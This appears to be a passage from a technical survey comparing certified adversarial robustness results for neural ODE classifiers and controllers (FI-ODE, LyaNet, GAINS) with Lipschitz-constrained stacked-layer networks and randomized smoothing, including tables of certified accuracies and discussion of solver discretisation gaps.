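The table gives their CIFAR-10 results for ε = 0.141, along with the required rate calculated from these formulas. CROWN, the linear bound propagation method, computes bounds around each grid point instead of using the fixed allowance.

| Method | N | Grid points | Required rate | Seconds | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz bound | 20 | 367,000 | 0.42 | 1.03 | 0% |
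| Lipschitz bound | 30 | 5.5 million | 0.35 | 1.37 | 27.4% |
| Lipschitz bound | 40 | 41.3 million | 0.31 | 2.8 | 33.5% |
| CROWN | 40 | 41.3 million | – | 240 | 42.3% |

The times are presumably per image. At 240 seconds each, 10,000 test images would keep one graphics processor busy for 28 days.

For the Lipschitz rows, Huang and colleagues take the Lipschitz constant with respect to the state to be 1 because the network's layers are orthogonal. This is not quite right, because the optimisation layer's limits change about twice as fast as the state. Wherever a limit is active, the velocity can therefore change faster than a constant of 1 allows. The CROWN result avoids this problem because the paper derives separate interval bounds for the optimisation layer.

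For ten classes the decision boundary has eight dimensions, so once the grid is fine enough, halving its spacing multiplies the number of points by 2⁸ = 256. With 100 classes and N = 40, the points at which 40 classes share the probability equally would alone number more than 10²⁷, and the allowance between grid points would be three times as large. The method avoids exponential growth in the number of state variables but grows exponentially in the number of classes, which makes it practical for ten classes but not for a hundred.

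### Training on the Lyapunov condition

The training method comes from Jimenez Rodriguez, Ames and Yue (2022), in *LyaNet*. Ordinary training looks only at the final state. LyaNet takes the classification loss itself as V and penalises every state at which V falls too slowly:

loss = max{0, ∇V · f(η, x) + κV(η)}.

If this penalty is zero everywhere, V shrinks at least as fast as e^(−κt). The penalty depends on one state at a time, so training can evaluate f at random states without solving the differential equation. In 100-dimensional state spaces, 500 random states were enough to estimate the loss reliably.

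A theorem guarantees LyaNet's robustness when the condition holds exactly, but the experiments measure only accuracy under attack. On CIFAR-10, LyaNet correctly classified 41.0% of images under PGD with an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, compared with 24.3% for a neural ODE with ordinary training. For perturbations of Euclidean length 127/255, the two were almost equal, at 61.8% and 61.1%.

FI-ODE makes all weight matrices orthogonal, so no layer can enlarge the difference between two inputs, which gives L_f = 1. It also changes the choice of training states over time. For the classifier, sampling starts with the whole simplex and shifts to the correct class region between epochs 11 and 60. For the controller, sampling concentrates on the boundary of the region to be certified. Classifier training uses 512 states per image and runs for 300 epochs with κ = 2, ten times the rate that the certificate needs.

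### Certified accuracy on digits and photographs

Huang and colleagues compare FI-ODE with equilibrium networks. The output z of such a network solves z = σ(Wz + Ux + b), where σ is the activation. This makes z a resting point of dz/dt = −z + σ(Wz + Ux + b), so the network resembles a neural ODE that runs for unlimited time. *Monotone operator equilibrium networks* (Winston and Kolter, 2020) puts these networks into a form that guarantees a unique output. *Estimating Lipschitz Constants of Monotone Deep Equilibrium Models* (Pabbaraju, Winston and Kolter, 2021) certifies them by bounding how far the output can move when the input changes. *Semialgebraic Representation of Monotone Deep Equilibrium Models and Applications to Certification* (2021) instead describes the equilibrium with polynomial constraints, which takes so much computation that the comparison covers only 100 images.

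All radii are Euclidean lengths, with pixel values from 0 to 1. The attack was AutoAttack for the FI-ODE model and PGD for the equilibrium networks.

| Data | Model | Radius | Clean | Under attack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Equilibrium, Lipschitz bound | 0.1 | 95.60% | 94.42% | 83.09% |
| | Equilibrium, polynomial constraints | 0.1 | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| | FI-ODE | 0.1 | 99.35% | 99.09% | 95.75% |
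| | Equilibrium, Lipschitz bound | 0.2 | 95.60% | 93.09% | 50.56% |
| | FI-ODE | 0.2 | 99.35% | 98.83% | 81.65% |
| CIFAR-10 | Equilibrium, Lipschitz bound | 0.141 | 66.66% | 50.51% | under 7.37% |
| | FI-ODE | 0.141 | 78.34% | 67.45% | 42.27% |

These radii are small. A perturbation of Euclidean length 0.1, spread evenly over a digit's 784 pixels, changes each pixel by less than one grey level. On CIFAR-10, 25% of the test images withstood the attack but received no certificate.

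The paper describes FI-ODE's certified robustness as the strongest overall among ODE-based models. That is fair for CIFAR-10 and for the larger MNIST radius. At radius 0.1, the polynomial method certified 99 of its 100 images, but the 95% confidence interval starts at about 94%, so it is unclear which method is better. The comparison also does not include another verifier for neural ODEs proper. Research on equilibrium networks has advanced too. Havens, Araujo and colleagues treat monotone equilibrium networks as a special case of a broader family with a built-in Lipschitz bound, and *Certified Robustness for Deep Equilibrium Models via Serialized Random Smoothing* (2024) reports certificates on ImageNet, obtained by classifying many noisy copies of each image.

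Huang and colleagues also trained CIFAR-10 models with parts of the method missing:

| Training | Clean | Under attack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the Lyapunov loss | 69.05% | 56.94% | 16.81% |
| Lyapunov loss and Lipschitz restriction | 73.15% | 64.87% | 41.43% |
| Lyapunov loss and sampling schedule | 82.83% | 74.81% | 0% |
| All three | 78.34% | 67.45% | 42.27% |

The model without the Lipschitz restriction did best under attack, yet none of its predictions could be certified. The restriction matters because the optimisation layer limits how large f_y − f_j can be. No class can lose probability faster than about twice its current value, so f_y − f_j is at most about 2 wherever y and j tie. With ε = 0.141, the condition f_y − f_j ≥ √2 L_f ε therefore cannot hold there once L_f exceeds 10. For a network without orthogonal layers, L_f is calculated as the product of the norms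 of all its weight matrices, which easily exceeds 10.

The sampling schedule added five points of clean accuracy but less than one point of certified accuracy. The paper reports one figure per variant and no spread between training runs, so the gain in certified accuracy may be noise.

### The first step already decides the class

All classes tie at the uniform starting point, so it lies on every class's decision boundary. For a certified image, class y's lead over every other class must grow there at a rate of at least √2 ε. The trajectory therefore enters the correct region immediately, and the prediction is the same for every final time T.

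It follows, though Huang and colleagues do not discuss it, that the same weights also give a certifiable stacked-layer network. This network evaluates f once at the uniform point and chooses the class with the largest velocity. It has Lipschitz constant 1, and its margin is at least √2 ε on every image that FI-ODE certifies, so no perturbation of length ε can change its answer on those images. Its certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 is therefore at least 42.27%, and may well be higher, since it does not have to meet the condition anywhere else on the boundary. Each certificate takes one evaluation of f instead of 41 million bounds.

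The invariance proof adds only that the state's later motion never reverses the first decision. Anyone who deploys the neural ODE needs this guarantee, but for this task the differential equation seems to make certification harder without making the classifier more robust. Finding out whether it helped during training would require a comparison with an ordinary orthogonal network trained directly.

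### Solver steps can leave an invariant region

Huang and colleagues certify the exact flow and do not bound the solver's error. A long solver step can cross the region's boundary even if the velocity there points inwards. For example, under dx/dt = −5(x − 0.1), the region x ≥ 0 is invariant because the velocity at 0 is 0.5, which points inwards. But an Euler step of length 0.5 from x = 1 lands at −1.25, outside the region.

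Some of FI-ODE's properties still hold after discretisation. Euler steps keep the sum of the probabilities at 1, and the limits in the optimisation layer keep every probability nonnegative as long as the steps are no longer than about 0.49. The first Euler step of a certified image lands in the correct region for the reason just given. Later steps start inside the region, where the certificate does not constrain the velocity, so they could overshoot the boundary. Short steps should prevent this, since the velocity changes little over a short distance, but a proof would need an explicit limit on the step length.

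Jimenez Rodriguez and colleagues had a related problem when they trained a larger version of LyaNet on coarse discretised trajectories. It was no more robust to ℓ∞ attacks than the same architecture with ordinary training. They suspect the coarse steps were the cause, because they had proved exponential stability only for continuous time.

### A segway that cannot fall

Control problems require a differential equation. Huang and colleagues trained a small network to balance a simulated segway, whose state consists of its tilt, speed and rate of tilting. Here V is a quadratic function ηᵀPη learned together with the controller, and the region V ≤ 0.15 is an ellipsoid around the upright position. The certificate has to hold when each of eleven physical parameters deviates by up to 2%.

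The table gives the share of trajectories that stayed in the region when an attack selected the 1,000 starting states. In the second column, the attack also selected the parameters.

| Training | Nominal parameters | Attacked parameters | Certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.0% | 50.4% | none |
| Lyapunov loss | 90.2% | 52.6% | none |
| + boundary sampling | 100% | 68.9% | nominal only |
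| + adversarial training | 100% | 97.8% | nominal only |
| + both | 100% | 100% | nominal and perturbed |

The boundary of the ellipsoid is two-dimensional, so a fine grid is feasible. Proving invariance for the nominal parameters took 3.1 seconds. With perturbed parameters it took 3,285 seconds, because no useful Lipschitz constant was available and CROWN had to cover ranges of states and parameters together. The proof assumes that the controller reacts continuously, but a digital controller holds each command until its next reading.

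### Changing the model instead of proving a property of it

Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Forward Invariance of Neural ODEs*, do not certify a fixed network. They correct it while it runs. The user supplies a function h with h ≥ 0 on the allowed states, for example the distance to an obstacle minus a safety margin. At each solver step, the method looks for the smallest change to some of the network's weights, or to its external input, such that

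∇h · f + α(h) ≥ 0,

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. Far from the obstacle, h may fall quickly. At the edge of the allowed set it may not fall at all. The velocity depends linearly on the weights of a linear last layer, so finding the change is a quadratic program, a standard kind of optimisation problem. For weights in earlier layers, the method steers the weights through an additional linear differential equation, which makes the constraint linear again.

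In a test on a spiral, the corrected neural ODEs stayed out of the forbidden areas, which the uncorrected one entered. The corrected models were also slightly more accurate, but took 2 to 19 times as long to run, depending on the layer and the number of weights adjusted. In 100 simulated overtaking manoeuvres with noisy lidar, a laser distance sensor, the correction prevented the collisions that the uncorrected model risked and kept the vehicle closer to the ideal path.

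The theorem assumes that the inequality holds at every moment, but the algorithm enforces it only at the solver's steps. Xiao and colleagues also claim safety between steps, but a strict proof would have to bound how much the inequality can deteriorate before the next correction.

This approach works for constraints that are known in advance, but it cannot replace FI-ODE for classification. In classification, the set to protect is the region of the correct class, and the correct class is unknown when the model runs. FI-ODE itself uses the same approach for one known constraint, which is that the state must remain a vector of probabilities.

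### Invariance without a grid

Later work has mostly dealt with control, and much of it tries to avoid checking a boundary point by point. Harapanahalli and Coogan (2024), in *Certified Robust Invariant Polytope Training in Neural Controlled ODEs*, use the doubled system of mixed monotonicity. For a box, this system bounds the outward velocity over each whole face. The box is invariant if the bounds show that the velocity never points outward on any face, so a d-dimensional box needs only 2d bounds.

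Many systems, however, have no invariant boxes. Suppose a mass has position p and velocity v, so that dp/dt = v, and a controller sets dv/dt = −2p − 3v. In the square where p and v lie between −1 and 1, the position is still increasing at the corner (1, 1), so the state leaves the square. Harapanahalli and Coogan cut off this corner and the opposite one by also requiring −1 ≤ p + v ≤ 1. On the side p = 1, v is now at most 0, so p does not increase. On the side v = 1, p lies between −1 and 0, so v falls. On the new side p + v = 1, p + v changes at the rate v − 2p − 3v = −2(p + v) = −2, so it falls too. The other three sides follow by symmetry, so the hexagon is invariant. The method handles such shapes by treating p + v as a third state variable.

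On the segway, it trained and certified a controller in 150 seconds, against 2,758 seconds for FI-ODE. Its region had about a hundredth of the volume of FI-ODE's, or roughly a fifth of the width in three dimensions. It also certified a platoon of 28 vehicles with 56 state variables in about 25 minutes. Placing a grid on the boundary would be impossible at that size.

Both methods train the controller to satisfy the conditions of the proof. Song, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Toward AI Trustworthiness*, look for invariant sets of controllers they cannot change, as a regulator would have to. They train an invertible network that maps the state space to new coordinates, in which a chosen box should be invariant. α,β-CROWN then checks whether one time step maps the box into itself. The method succeeded on all 45 test systems. A box in the new coordinates corresponds to a curved region in the original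 ones, so the method is not restricted to polytopes. Because the check uses time steps, the proof covers the discretised system rather than the continuous one, which is the reverse of FI-ODE's limitation.

Other designs build invariance into the architecture. *Goal-Conditioned Neural ODEs with Guaranteed Safety and Stability* (2026) uses an invertible map g from the safe set to the unit ball, so that 1 − |g(x)|² is a barrier function by construction. *Safe-by-Design Learning via Energy-based Neural Networks* (2026) builds the dynamics around an energy function whose level sets trap the state, and cites the poor scaling of grids and exact solvers as the reason. These designs need no search after training, but the designer must specify the region to protect beforehand. This is possible for a motion planner when the positions of the walls are known, but a classifier's region depends on the image.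 Proving that the right region traps the state still takes a check for every image.

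## Certified accuracies compared with those of stacked-layer networks

Few neural ODE classifiers have published certificates, and their tests differ in norm, radius and number of images. The table below gives the main results, all with deterministic guarantees. It omits SLR and GoTube, which give statistical guarantees, because their developers did not test them on image classifiers.

| Data | Model | Norm and radius | Clean | Certified | Test images | What the proof covers |
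|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Linear ODE block, three convolutional models | ℓ∞, 0.008 | 96.0–98.1% | 86–100% | 50 | Exact flow |
| MNIST | GAINS, trained at 0.11 | ℓ∞, 0.1 | 95.5% | 89.0% | 1,000 | Modified adaptive solver |
| MNIST | GAINS, trained at 0.22 | ℓ∞, 0.2 | 91.8% | 79.7% | 1,000 | Modified adaptive solver |
| Fashion-MNIST | GAINS, trained at 0.11 | ℓ∞, 0.1 | 75.1% | 62.5% | 1,000 | Modified adaptive solver |
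| MNIST | FI-ODE | ℓ2, 0.1 | 99.35% | 95.75% | 10,000 | Exact flow |
| MNIST | FI-ODE | ℓ2, 0.2 | 99.35% | 81.65% | 10,000 | Exact flow |
| CIFAR-10 | FI-ODE | ℓ2, 0.141 | 78.34% | 42.27% | 10,000 | Exact flow |

The first row has the highest percentages but is the least informative. Its radius is less than a twelfth of the smallest GAINS radius, its test counted unchanged predictions even when they were wrong, and its models are equivalent to stacked-layer networks.

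### Comparing the two norms

An ℓ∞ ball of radius 0.1 lets all 784 pixels of a digit change by 0.1 at once, a Euclidean distance of 0.1 · √784 = 2.8. It contains the ℓ2 ball of radius 0.1, since no single pixel can change by more than the total Euclidean distance. A proof for the ℓ∞ ball therefore covers the ℓ2 ball of the same radius, but an ℓ2 proof at radius 0.1 covers only an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1/28, or about 0.9 grey levels.

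This allows a one-sided comparison of GAINS and FI-ODE. At radius 0.2, GAINS's 79.7% is also a lower bound on its certified accuracy in the ℓ2 norm, and FI-ODE's certified accuracy in that norm is 81.65%. The difference is smaller than the variation between GAINS's training runs, and GAINS's proofs cover a much larger region around each image. But GAINS misclassifies 8% of the unperturbed digits, compared with less than 1% for FI-ODE. At radius 0.1, FI-ODE's 95.75% is well above GAINS's lower bound of 89.0%, although a proof made for the ℓ2 ball might certify more of GAINS's images.

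### Stacked layers on the same tasks

MNIST at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1 is nearly solved for stacked-layer networks. In *CTBENCH*, Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024) retrained the same seven-layer convolutional network with each of the main certified-training methods, tuning them carefully. Plain interval training reached a certified accuracy of 98.26%. The best method, TAPS, uses intervals for the first part of the network and an attack for the rest, and it reached 98.52%. In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) combined the interval loss with guidance from an adversarially trained teacher network. The resulting network had a clean accuracy of 99.25% and a certified accuracy of 98.53%.

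GAINS certifies 9.5 points fewer images than the stacked-layer network, leaving 11% without a certificate instead of 1.5%. Recent progress does not explain the gap, because interval training had already reached 97.95% in 2021, two years before GAINS. Melis and colleagues also certified 93.98% at a radius of 0.3, more than GAINS certified at 0.1. On CIFAR-10 they certified 65.08% at 2/255, while GAINS certified 57.1% at a radius about eight times smaller.

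For ℓ2 perturbations, the usual approach is to build a network whose Lipschitz constant is at most 1. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) explain in *Lipschitz Thinking* that the margin between such a network's two highest scores, divided by √2, is a certified radius. Computing this radius takes one ordinary pass through the network, whereas FI-ODE's tightest certificate took 240 seconds.

*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) reports the best current results. Its layers multiply by orthogonal matrices, shift parts of the image sideways, and take absolute values of some entries. The table compares LipNeXt with FI-ODE and with older Lipschitz networks, including BRONet. BRONet, from *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2025), is built from orthogonal reflections. Cayley and LOT are earlier ways of making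 layers orthogonal. A radius of 0.141 is 36/255.

| CIFAR-10 model | Year | Parameters | Clean | Certified at 36/255 | Certified at 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FI-ODE | 2022 | – | 78.3% | 42.3% | – |
| Cayley | 2021 | 21 million | 74.6% | 61.4% | 32.1% |
| LOT | 2022 | 18 million | 77.1% | 64.3% | 36.3% |
| BRONet | 2025 | 68 million | 81.6% | 70.6% | 42.5% |
| LipNeXt | 2026 | 64 million | 81.5% | 71.2% | 45.9% |
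| LipNeXt | 2026 | 256 million | 85.0% | 73.2% | 43.3% |
| LipNeXt, with generated images | 2026 | 512 million | 92.7% | 81.7% | 55.8% |

The last model was also trained on images from a diffusion model, so comparing it with FI-ODE is not fair. Without such images, the gap is still 29 to 31 points. The smaller LipNeXt certifies more images at three times the radius than FI-ODE does at 36/255. Even the Cayley network from 2021 is 19 points ahead of FI-ODE, although its clean accuracy is lower.

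On MNIST in the ℓ2 norm, *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks* lists 95.7% as the best certified accuracy at a radius of 0.3, and *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) reports that its own network scores only 0.3 percentage points lower. FI-ODE has the same certified accuracy, but at a radius of only 0.1.

### Loose proofs or weaker networks

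Accuracy under attack limits how much of each gap could come from loose proofs. For the GAINS model at 0.1, a perfect verifier could add at most 2.5 points, so at least 7 points of the 9.5-point gap must come from the trained network. For FI-ODE on CIFAR-10, a perfect verifier could add up to 25 points, but the resulting 67.45% would still be below what the smaller LipNeXt certifies.

Loose bounds can also reduce accuracy during training. GAINS trains on a worst-case loss computed from intervals, and if the intervals are too wide, the network has to sacrifice accuracy to narrow them. Adversarial training uses no bounds, so it can show whether the two kinds of model also differ without them. Zeqiri and colleagues' adversarially trained neural ODE kept 95.4% accuracy under PGD, while Mao and colleagues' adversarially trained stacked-layer network kept 98.97% under the stronger AutoAttack. Their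 clean accuracies were almost equal, at 99.2% and 99.47%. Some of the difference between the two kinds of model therefore appears even without interval bounds.

GAINS certified no images for its adversarially trained model, but this problem isn't unique to neural ODEs. A verifier that combines linear bounds with branch and bound, given 1,000 seconds per image, could not certify any of the first ten digit images for Mao and colleagues' adversarially trained network.

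### Repeated steps

Depth is the most obvious possible cause of the remaining gap. Mao and colleagues note that the error of interval bounds grows exponentially with the number of layers, which is why some researchers now recommend wider networks instead of deeper ones. GAINS's solver, dopri5, evaluates f six times in sequence to compute one step, and f contains two convolutions, so a single step passes through twelve convolutions, more than the whole seven-layer network. This count somewhat overstates the problem, because the solver multiplies each evaluation by the step length before adding it to the state.

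Repeated steps cannot explain FI-ODE's result, because its proof does not use them. But FI-ODE has to meet its condition everywhere on the decision boundary, whereas a Lipschitz network needs only a large enough margin at its output.

Depth also need not loosen a Lipschitz bound. If every layer has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, so does the whole network, regardless of depth. On 400 ImageNet classes with an ℓ2 radius of 1, Hu and colleagues raised certified accuracy from 22.4% with 8 layers to 26.9% with 64, and it was 26.8% with 128. The equivalent condition for a neural ODE is a logarithmic norm of at most zero.

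### Lipschitz layers based on differential equations

Some successful stacked-layer networks use such flows. Skew orthogonal convolutions (SOC), which Sahil Singla and Soheil Feizi introduced in 2021, compute e^S for a matrix S with Sᵀ = −S. This is the flow of dx/dt = Sx at time 1, and it preserves all distances, like the rotation in the earlier examples. A network of these layers, with activations between them, reached a certified accuracy of 62.6% on CIFAR-10 at radius 36/255.

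The convex potential layer of Meunier and colleagues (2022) goes further, since it includes the activation σ:

x − (2/‖A‖²) Aᵀσ(Ax).

The layer x ↦ x − (2/‖A‖²)Aᵀσ(Ax) is an Euler step for dx/dt = −Aᵀσ(Ax) with step length 2/‖A‖², where ‖A‖ is the largest factor by which A stretches a vector. If the activation σ has slopes between 0 and 1, the layer's Jacobian is I − (2/‖A‖²)AᵀDA, where D is the diagonal matrix of slopes. The eigenvalues of AᵀDA lie between 0 and ‖A‖², so those of the Jacobian lie between −1 and 1. Because the Jacobian is also symmetric, it cannot lengthen any vector, so the layer cannot increase the distance between two inputs. Networks of these layers had a certified accuracy of 64.4%.

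The contractive networks of Zakwan and colleagues lost their guarantee when Euler steps replaced the flow. The convex potential layer avoids this by tying the step length to the weights. Its result suggests that networks based on continuous-time ideas can have good certificates as long as the proof covers the discrete step. But a network built from these layers is still a stacked-layer network, with different weights in each layer and no adaptive solver.

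Certificates for these networks can also fail for numerical reasons. SOC layers compute e^S from an infinite series, and Lai and colleagues point out that truncating it can give the layers a Lipschitz constant above 1. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, found counterexamples to the certificates of a formally verified certifier, which assumed that the network ran in exact arithmetic. Someone who controls the weights can exploit rounding to obtain false certificates for ordinary test images. Rounding also affects the "exact flow" entries in the first table, in addition to the solver's error.

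### Size, data and tuning

Model size explains little of the gap on CIFAR-10. Quadrupling LipNeXt's parameters raised its certified accuracy at 36/255 by two points. The largest convex potential network, with 236 million parameters, only matched the LOT network with 18 million. The type of layer can matter more. The formally verified certifier's network, which used dense ReLU layers, had a clean accuracy of only 57.7% on CIFAR-10.

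The training recipe affects certified accuracy more than the type of layer does. Hu and colleagues reproduce a comparison in which Lai and colleagues trained seven types of Lipschitz network with generated images. All had between 59 and 83 million parameters, and their certified accuracies ranged only from 76.4% to 78.3%. The Cayley network reached 77.7%, 16 points more than the smaller 2021 version, which was trained without generated images. Anyone comparing only the published results for each type would have attributed much of this difference to the layers.

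Tuning a mature method brings smaller gains. Mao and colleagues corrected errors in how earlier programs handled batch normalisation, a standard rescaling of layer values, and searched for better regularisation settings. These changes added 0.3 points on MNIST at 0.1 and 3.1 points on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 for plain interval training. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) reports that several methods perform nearly equally on MNIST at 0.3 after a thorough search, and attributes this to a limit of interval-based training. On other benchmarks, its search mostly raised clean accuracy, while certified accuracy changed little.

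Tuning would therefore have to help neural ODEs much more than ordinary networks to close the 9.5-point gap on MNIST. This is possible, because the usual refinements, such as an initialisation that keeps the boxes from growing, assume a fixed stack of layers, and few people have tried to adapt them. Sayed and colleagues' 2026 overview of neural ODE tools lists ten entries, all of which analyse models that are already trained. It leaves out GAINS and FI-ODE, which also train models to be certifiable.

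The data may limit certified accuracy. Zhang and Sun (2024), in *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*, estimate that no classifier can exceed 67.49% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10, because perturbations make the classes overlap. The estimate presumably applies to a perturbation radius of 2/255, since they compare it with a record of 62.84% at that radius. Melis and colleagues have since come within 2.4 points of the estimated limit. Such a limit applies to every architecture, so it can't explain why neural ODEs do worse than stacked-layer networks.

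### What a matched experiment would need

Published results don't let us separate these explanations because the models differ in too many ways. Zeqiri and colleagues compare training methods for one neural ODE architecture, and Huang and colleagues compare FI-ODE with other ODE-based models. Yan and colleagues matched neural ODEs with convolutional networks of similar size, but they measured accuracy under attack, not certified accuracy.

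A matched experiment would keep the encoder, the output layer and the number of parameters the same, and change only the middle of the network. The first version could use GAINS's adaptive solver, the second could solve the same f with a fixed number of Euler steps, and the third could replace those steps with an equal number of residual blocks that have separate weights. The difference between the first two would measure the effect of adaptive steps, and the difference between the last two would measure the effect of sharing weights. Varying the number of steps would measure the effect of depth.

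All versions would need the same images, radius, training schedule and number of tuning runs, and each would need several training runs. The verifier also has to suit the training method. In *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026), a verifier based on linear programming certified 42% of the MNIST images for one network and 88% for another with the same architecture. The second network had been trained with the type of bound the verifier uses. Training a neural ODE with GAINS's intervals and then judging every model with one unrelated verifier could by itself produce a gap of this size.

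### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing avoids the problem of bounding a deep network by treating it as a black box. It adds Gaussian noise to the image many times, runs the network on each noisy copy, and returns the class with the most votes. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise in each pixel, and p the probability that a noisy copy receives class y. If p is above one half, the vote stays at y for every perturbation of Euclidean length less than

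σ · z(p),

where z(p) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p.

Suppose an attacker moves the image by δ, which moves the cloud of noisy copies by the same amount. The region that the network assigns to y can have any shape, but for a given p, the region that loses the most probability is a half-space whose boundary is perpendicular to δ. In that worst case, y keeps its majority until the length of δ reaches σ · z(p). With σ = 0.25, a probability of 0.714 is enough to certify a radius of 0.141.

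The argument does not depend on the network's internal structure, so the number of layers and the choice of solver make no difference. A neural ODE with an ordinary adaptive solver is as easy to certify as a single layer.

The certifier has to estimate p by sampling, so the guarantee is statistical. Unlike GoTube, it does not need samples near the worst perturbation, because the theorem covers the worst case. It estimates a single probability, which takes no more samples in high dimensions than in low ones. If all of 100,000 noisy copies receive the same class, p is at least 0.99993 with 99.9% confidence, which gives a radius of 3.8σ. Certifying a neural ODE this way requires solving the differential equation 100,000 times per image.

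Smoothing is much weaker for ℓ∞ perturbations. Certifying MNIST at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1 requires a Euclidean radius of 2.8. Even with 100,000 unanimous votes, the noise level σ would have to be at least 0.73, while pixel values range only from 0 to 1. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) also describes certified ℓ∞ radii as inherently small.

Smoothing certifies all networks in the same way, so it could help to compare them. If a neural ODE and a matched residual network received different certified accuracies, the difference would have to come from their behaviour under noise, not from loose layer-by-layer bounds.

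The certificate applies only to the majority vote over noisy copies of an image. The neural ODE itself may misclassify an image inside the certified radius, as long as most noisy copies around that image still receive the right class, so running the model once per image gives no guarantee. Because the vote is on the final class, the certificate also doesn't cover the intermediate states, which matter when a neural ODE controls a vehicle.

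When randomized smoothing ignores the network's structure, the certified radius is smaller than it could be. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) included an estimate of the Lipschitz constant in the calculation for a Lipschitz network trained with noise on CIFAR-10. This brought the certified accuracy closer to the accuracy under attack, although the paper presents it as an approximation, not an exact guarantee. For a neural ODE, a proven bound on the logarithmic norm would give a Lipschitz constant for the flow, so smoothing could use the dynamics.
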